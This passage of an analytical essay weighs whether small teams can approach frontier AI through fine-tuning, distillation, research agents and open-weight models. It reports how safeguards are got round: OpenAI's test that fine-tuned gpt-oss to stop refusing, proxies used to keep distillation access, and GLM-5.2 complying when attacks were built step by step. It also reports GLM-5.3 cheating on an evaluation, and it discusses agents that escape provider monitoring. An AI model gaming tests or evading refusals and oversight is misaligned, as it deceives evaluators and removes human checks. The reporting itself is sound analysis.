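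These prices are for one successful run. A developer whose final runs took the same share of research compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai would spend perhaps $5 million to $11 million on compute to complete a $1.1 million run. A start-up like Mirendil could pay that from its first funding round, but an individual almost certainly couldn't.

The decline also helps only developers who know the better methods. The sixfold estimate comes from frontier models, and the companies that build most of them keep their training methods private. If the methods take a year to reach everyone else, a small team waits 3.6 years for its $1.1 million run instead of 2.6.

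## How far fine-tuning and distillation carry a small team

A small team can avoid that wait by starting from a model that someone else has trained. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues turned an ordinary open-weight model into a good reasoning model with 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition math. The training run took roughly 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the EU's threshold, and would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

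The $14 cost excludes most of what made the result possible. Alibaba had paid to train the original model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions the team used to fine-tune it.

### How the methods work

Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a small set of requests paired with good answers. Someone has to supply the answers.

Adjusting every parameter of a big model takes a lot of memory, because the training algorithm stores several extra numbers for each parameter it changes. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The team freezes the original parameters, which sit in large tables called matrices, and trains only a small correction to each one:

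new matrix = frozen matrix + (d × r matrix) × (r × d matrix)

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million parameters. If the rank r is 32, the adapter's two thin matrices hold 2 × 8,192 × 32, or about 524,000, so the team trains 1/128 as many parameters. The whole model still has to run on every example, so an adapter saves much more memory than computation.

Reinforcement learning needs no written answers, only a way to score attempts. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used it to train a rank-32 adapter for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The training took 1,700 programming tasks and 64 Nvidia H200 chips. The model made eight attempts at each task, and automatic checks scored every attempt by the share of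 the requested features that worked. An attempt that broke something in the existing software scored zero. The algorithm then compared the eight:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Even a long attempt produces only one score, so the model gets little information from it. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that training a small adapter can therefore work as well as training every parameter.

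The formula also shows why reinforcement learning needs a reasonably capable model to start from. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would get eight identical scores about two thirds of the time. Partial credit helps, but only if the model can make some progress on the task.

Distillation gets around this because the teacher supplies the successful attempts. The student usually trains on them by supervised fine-tuning, as in s1.

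### Bringing out ability and adding it

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly in math and science, and had Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve and picked 1,000 of the rest, covering 50 fields. To make the finished model reason for longer, they suppressed the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to correct a mistake.

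| Model | AIME 2024 (math) | MATH500 (math) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, 1,000 examples | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1, 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

On the AIME test, which has only 30 questions, s1 went from eight correct answers to 17, compared with 18 for Gemini, its teacher model. On the science questions, where factual knowledge probably matters more, s1 stayed well behind both OpenAI models.

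Only 53.6% of the solutions s1 trained on had correct answers, which suggests that it mainly learned to reason at length rather than learning more mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the experiment that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. But the choice of examples mattered a lot, since the model did much worse on AIME when the team trained it on 1,000 examples picked at random.

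Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning adds ability by giving the original model many attempts at the same problem. If the original model eventually succeeds, training has mostly made a rare success common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tried this with a small Qwen model and 29 grade-school math problems that the model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

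Even smaller interventions can bring out hidden ability. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response brought its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. In *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, Franzen (2026) reports that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra directly edit the parameters of a small Qwen model. Astra changed about 0.016% of them, or roughly 130,000 numbers, and the model's score on a math test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. That seems like too few changes to hold much new mathematics.

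There is also evidence that reinforcement learning creates something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to reasoning) that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes simple steps reliable enough for the model to combine them into solutions it couldn't reach before.

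Both sides could be right. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task about once in 13 attempts. It could already do every step before the training, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a research review, concludes that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model. Reinforcement learning sharpens what the model can already do and may unlock new behavior near the limit of its competence. The review also covers work in which distillation from a stronger teacher let the student model solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

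*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) fits this account. A teacher model wrote practice tasks and supplied most of the training records, and the student then solved exam tasks it had never solved before. Its pass rate on a separate set of course exercises more than doubled, but almost all of the gain came from exercises that needed a single idea, and it still scored close to zero on those that combined several.

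### Noeri's specialized models

A small team may not need general ability if it can beat the leading models at one job. Noeri, a start-up founded by Stanford professors, claims to do this for its customers. Dina's *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the company had raised $110 million by November. A week later, Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) presented results on eight benchmarks of professional and scientific work.

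Noeri's automated loop starts from an open-weight model and improves the model, its training data and its harness (the software that gives the model tools and instructions). For the results below, the loop started from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives each system's best score in Noeri's own tests.

| Benchmark | Field | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB | Law | 40.5% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
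| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Business operations | 50.4% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| PRBench | Finance and law | 66.0% | 55.4% | 40.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | Healthcare | 66.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 57.5% | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| MLCR | Medical records | 79.9% | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | Drug discovery | 75.7% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| LabBench2 | Biology research | 80.0% | 70.3% | 81.4% |

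Noeri leads by at least ten points on the first three and by about five in healthcare. On the other four, it is roughly level with the better of the two closed models. It is also often far cheaper. An EnterpriseOps-Gym task costs about 2 cents with Noeri's system and 39 cents with Opus 5.5 at its best setting.

The results don't show how much of Noeri's performance comes from fine-tuning. On PRBench, DeepSeek's unmodified model scored 48.7% at 1.8 cents a task. Noeri's cheapest version scored 57.4% at 2.1 cents, and its best scored 66.0% at 13 cents. About half of the 17-point gain came at nearly the same cost as DeepSeek's model, and the rest came at about seven times that cost. The harness could account for part of either half, and a better harness might help Claude too.

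Anthropic and OpenAI also sell better models than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Outside the fields Noeri has trained for, its starting model can be much weaker than even those two. On a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the unmodified DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2% of attempts, compared with 9.2% for Opus 5.5. Noeri could presumably specialize a model for tax too, but it would have to repeat the work for each new field.

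### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Gains from training seem to carry over well to similar work. After training on 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside programming benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried, though they ran each only once. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours and resemble nothing in the training set, it solved five tasks instead of one, out of a small sample of 20.

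The original model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested features. Mehta and colleagues think the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training taught it to finish a job, for example by covering every requirement and writing better tests of its own work. Such habits could be useful outside programming. When the same group earlier trained a model only on office work, its score on one programming benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

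Training helps less on tasks that are less like the training tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a model on 100 simple games, and its average score on them rose from 0.012 to 0.319. On 31 reasoning tasks outside the games, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points higher than one trained on math problems by the same method. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), training for one application raised scores on five other benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

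Specialization can also make a model worse at other things. The small specialist models in *KALAVAI* (2026) steadily got worse outside their own domain as they improved within it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found losses on unrelated tasks, and recovered part of them by freezing the components that the fine-tuning task and the unrelated task shared. Such losses are acceptable in a model built for one purpose, but not in one meant to match the frontier in general ability.

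Specialization may not even help in the chosen field. *ELBench* (2026) compared nine models on education, and neither of the two built for education came first in either part of the test. This may be because good teaching has no agreed right answer to train against. Specialization has worked best in areas such as math, code and clinical diagnosis, where answers are easy to check.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

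A malicious team might want only one dangerous skill from a model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous such a team could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that role, they trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology version could search the web, and the hacking version practiced on 264 security puzzles.

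For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 in both fields. In biology they added three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, by one point, and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

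The hacking version barely improved and stayed below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded neither version reached its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But it also had better training methods than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that more elaborate tools might have helped. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight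 models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become.

The study is much less reassuring about today's models. Mehta and colleagues used an adapter and 64 chips to reduce similar weaknesses in a newer model, including a tendency to stop before finishing the job. Newer open-weight models also start out more capable. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash scores 88.1 on the cybersecurity test CyberGym, above every rival with a listed score. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

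### The accusations against Chinese developers

A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model is limited to what others have released. It can acquire some abilities that no open-weight model has by distilling a closed model, and American companies say their Chinese rivals have done this on a huge scale.

According to Mahmood's April testimony, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and others were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Just Security reports that DeepSeek employees allegedly wrote code to collect the models' outputs automatically and used third-party services to hide their identity. Anthropic made similar accusations, and in April so did the White House, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

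The most detailed accusations came on September 8, in the advisory from the FBI and two other agencies that disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted. The agencies say that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They also say the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but not that it ordered it.

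None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Developers in the two countries do borrow from each other, at least openly. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

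Some researchers doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. When US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, AI experts pointed to the lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The more efficient attention methods that Burke described are another possible explanation. Chinese companies also have more good chips than one would expect under the export controls. Lawfare notes that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware after failing to train it on Huawei's, and that it could do so because Chinese companies can still get older chips and some restricted ones.

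The scale of the alleged copying suggests that distillation only partly explains the models' capabilities. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from an American model would be about 0.02% of that amount. That could still improve the finished model a great deal, since 1,000 examples were enough for s1, but it couldn't replace pretraining. The delay behind American models, which Just Security puts at about seven months on average since 2023, could result from copying or simply from having less compute.

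### The ceiling that other developers set

Choosing a better starting model can matter much more than the work a small team does on it. Mehta and colleagues raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on DeepSWE by about 12 points. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% on the same version of the benchmark, 43 points above Kimi's original score. The test conditions may have differed, but a team could probably have gained more by switching models than by training the old one. Noeri's score on AutomationBench also rose, from 57.5% to 67.8%, when it started from Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though each task cost about five times as much.

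The team also benefits from the money already spent on developing the starting model. Pretraining takes approximately six operations per parameter per token, so training on 45 trillion tokens requires 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP per billion active parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $300,000 per billion active parameters, excluding failed experiments.

This makes small teams dependent on decisions they don't control. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing weights, small teams could keep using the existing models, but their starting point would no longer improve. Access to closed models for distillation is even less secure. Their developers can block accounts or hide the reasoning that makes the best training data, and the September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. So far, some distillers have got around such barriers. ASIS International,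 an association of security professionals, cites a congressional finding that Chinese firms kept their access through proxies and resellers after American laboratories tightened their controls.

A small team using fine-tuning and distillation can plausibly match or beat the leading general models at a narrow task, especially one where answers are easy to check. Its model will probably remain about as far behind the frontier in general ability as the best model the team can download. To get further, the team has to pay for its own pretraining, as Magic and Mirendil did.

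## Whether AI agents can replace a large research staff

Mirendil built Mirendil-Base with one researcher and a set of AI agents. If agents can generally write code, run experiments and diagnose faults, headcount no longer limits what a team can attempt, though compute, data and good judgment still do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a scenario in which AI does much of the development while people still choose the direction of research. In that scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of an organization of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a further scenario, AI systems design their own successors and, as The Decoder reports, only compute limits the pace. That would favor the developers with the most chips.

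### The nanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out chips and training tools, ran one of the largest public tests of AI agents as researchers and published the results in August 2026 as *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents worked mainly on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters at each step.

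Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips, no internet access and no human help. It started from a script that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record was 2,600. To claim a new record, the agent had to train the model eight times and get an average loss slightly below the target, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect then calculated:

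share of the gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The table gives some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Gap closed by best run | Gap closed after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 82% | 41% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 36% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 52% | 24% | not listed | 3.6 |
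| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 19% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 20% | 13% | 194 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, compared with 21% for the human record. Its run took about 1,700 chip-hours. At $4 an hour, twice the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the run would cost less than $7,000 plus the price of the model's tokens, which almost any start-up could afford.

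Part of Fable 5's lead comes from running longer. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps, or eight percentage points, after 24 hours, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that stage is weak evidence of a real difference. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so these runs are probably better than typical.

The models mostly had the same ideas, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single test, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but closed less of the gap. An agent that learns more from each experiment is especially valuable to a small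 team, which can't run many.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, which is a problem for a team that wants to lead. But Magic credits its efficiency to dozens of changes, and the best agents were good at combining known ideas. It is less clear whether their discoveries would still work in a large training run. Many of the ideas Magic tried did not, and Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that speedrun methods scale. Some do, such as Muon, an optimizer developed for the speedrun that Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2.

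Agents have become much better at the NanoGPT speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reduced the step count to 2,930, below a human baseline of 2,990. Opus and a GPT-5.5 agent used about 14,000 chip-hours between them. By August, Kimi K3 could reach 2,930 steps in about 700 chip-hours without internet access.

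### Work that is hard to score

The speedrun gives an agent a number to minimize, but much research has no such number. METR tested publicly available models on both kinds of work for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. On its earlier tasks, the length of task that the best recent models could complete had been doubling about every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

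Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since nobody can quickly score the choice of a research direction.

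METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates of what a particular model can do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran an earlier METR analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

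Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google sees. By OpenAI's figure, a model that benchmarks suggest can manage a 33-hour task would manage only a one-hour task. A person would then have to divide the work into many small pieces and check the results, which limits how many agents one researcher can direct.

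### How much research AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

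In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude may be a biased judge of its own contribution, and these percentages don't measure how much faster the research went.

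METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

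A doubling of progress could reflect more than a doubling of labor. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, that would take about 3.5 times as much labor if compute were unchanged. But Tadepalli thinks growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If that's right, agents contributed less than METR guessed. Either way, these figures come from a company that still has a large research staff, so they don't show that agents can replace one.

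Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anyone can pay to use Claude, so Anthropic evidently believes its rivals lack useful knowledge that they can't get from the model.

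### Labor and experiment compute

How much a small team gains from agents depends on whether extra labor is useful without extra chips. Suppose a large developer has 1,000 researchers and a million chips, while a small one, like Larkspur, has 10 researchers and 25,000 chips. Each researcher counts as one unit of labor, and every 1,000 chips count as one unit of compute. Agents then multiply labor tenfold at both companies.

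If labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, the rate of progress equals whichever is smaller, because progress requires both ideas and the compute to test them. If they are good substitutes, the rate equals their average, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Tadepalli's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, falls between these two cases.

| Substitution | Small developer's speedup | Large developer's speedup | Large developer's lead before agents | Lead after agents |
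|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.5x | none | 100x | 40x |
| Tadepalli's formula | 3.5x | 3.5x | 66x | 66x |
| Easy | 3.6x | 5.5x | 57x | 88x |

If labor and chips are poor substitutes, the large developer gains nothing from agents because its researchers were already using all its chips. The small developer had more chips than its ten researchers could use, so agents help until all the chips are in use. It is then 40 times slower than the large developer, which has 40 times as many chips. If labor and chips are easy to substitute, the large developer gains more than the small one because labor made up a larger share of its resources.

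So agents narrow the lead in this example only if the small team had too few people for its chips. If it had 10,000 chips instead of 25,000, and people and chips were poor substitutes for each other, it would gain nothing from agents.

A small team might also add proportionally more agents than a large one. If it multiplied its labor a hundredfold while the large developer stayed at tenfold, the large developer's lead would be 40x under poor substitution, 19x under Tadepalli's formula and 11x under easy substitution. This would help the small team a lot but still leave it behind in every case.

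Researchers disagree about how easily one research input can replace another. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and need code and other work in fixed proportions, their output could at most double even if code took no time to write. Others at METR disagree. The speedrun offers some evidence that substitution is easier, since Opus 5 got further than GPT-5.6 Sol with less than a third of the experiments. But those experiments were tiny, and a frontier developer may have to test an idea at a much larger scale before trusting it.

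### The gap between internal and released models

The example assumes that both companies have equally good agents, but a large developer can use its new models before anyone else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Its unreleased models make the acceleration clearer.

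The delay before outsiders get equivalent models may be short. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two unreleased models on METR's chart with public models of the same date. The unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. But dprkay thinks each pair came from the same pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't cover newer models still in development. The delay can also be longer when a company restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

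Access to a better model can speed up research work considerably. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a small pilot on a single task, and the two models are further apart than dprkay's pairs.

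Large developers can also run many more copies of an AI agent. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The figure is loose, and the gap would be much smaller for a start-up with a billion dollars than for an ordinary customer.

Still, a small team can rent a good research agent without paying to develop it, and labor may be its scarcest resource. A junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI or Anthropic is roughly fifty times what the chips for Fable 5's speedrun would cost. The agent can't replace that researcher's judgment, but it can do a lot of the work that would otherwise take several more people.

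### Renting agents from regulated companies

A small team that rents its agents from Anthropic or OpenAI depends on companies already covered by rules for large developers. The provider could in principle notice that a customer's agents were designing a frontier training run and limit the account or alert a regulator. Anthropic already monitors agents on its own systems before they act. In August its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Monitoring customers this way would be harder to justify, because it would expose their private research and give a large developer power over potential competitors.

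A team can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own chips, where no provider sees what its agents do. In the speedrun, Kimi K3's best run came within two percentage points of Opus 5's, although it was well behind after the first day. Fable 5 closed far more of the gap than either, so a team had to accept a weaker agent than the best it could rent if it wanted one that no large developer could monitor or switch off.

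## Whether dangerous capability appears below the frontier

Helping a novice make a biological weapon might take only a fixed level of ability. For any harm like that, a dangerous team may need only a weaker model that no large developer can monitor.

Other risks come mainly from the leading developers. People are most likely to lose control of one of the strongest AI systems, because nothing they can use to supervise it is as capable. Automated AI research also favors whichever developer is ahead and has the most chips. Cyberattacks fall in between, because breaking into an outdated server takes a fixed amount of skill, but defenders with a better model may fix the flaw first.

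### How far behind open-weight models are

There is no good measure of how far small teams lag behind the frontier, but evaluators measure the lag of open-weight models, which any team can download. The developers of these models aren't necessarily small. The stock market valued Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, at $65 billion in July. Its revenue was much smaller, at $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic took in that much in about fourteen hours during the third quarter of 2026.

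CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fits an ability score to each model and a difficulty to each task, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. It measures a model's lag as the time since a leading American model first had about the same ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten. In April 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, got 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time.

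Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its capabilities index and lists its results for narrower skills in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index.

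| Source | Open-weight model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
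| The Decoder | Several | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Several | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and then fell, while Epoch AI's figure for general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

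Open-weight developers also seem to need much less compute than the leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. At $2 per chip-hour, Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $6.5 million.

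### Why the lag can mislead

Developers can choose tests on which their models do well. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, while CAISI estimated eight. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't train for. Models can also inflate their own scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the evaluation company Irregular found the model breaking its instructions.

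The lag also leaves out any jump the leaders have made since the model that was matched. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 51, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60, as yaroslavvb points out. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking. AISI therefore warned that its figures were not a prediction of when open-weight models would match Mythos.

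Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

For a criminal, though, the practical gap may be smaller than the benchmark gap, because CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets these models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop attacks step by step as an agent. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language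 forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2's safeguards were to get around.

### Hacking tests of open-weight models

Open-weight models improved quickly at hacking in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's hardest published comparison uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, got to step 11 on average. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released a month later, got to step 17. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

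Kimi K3 was even further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

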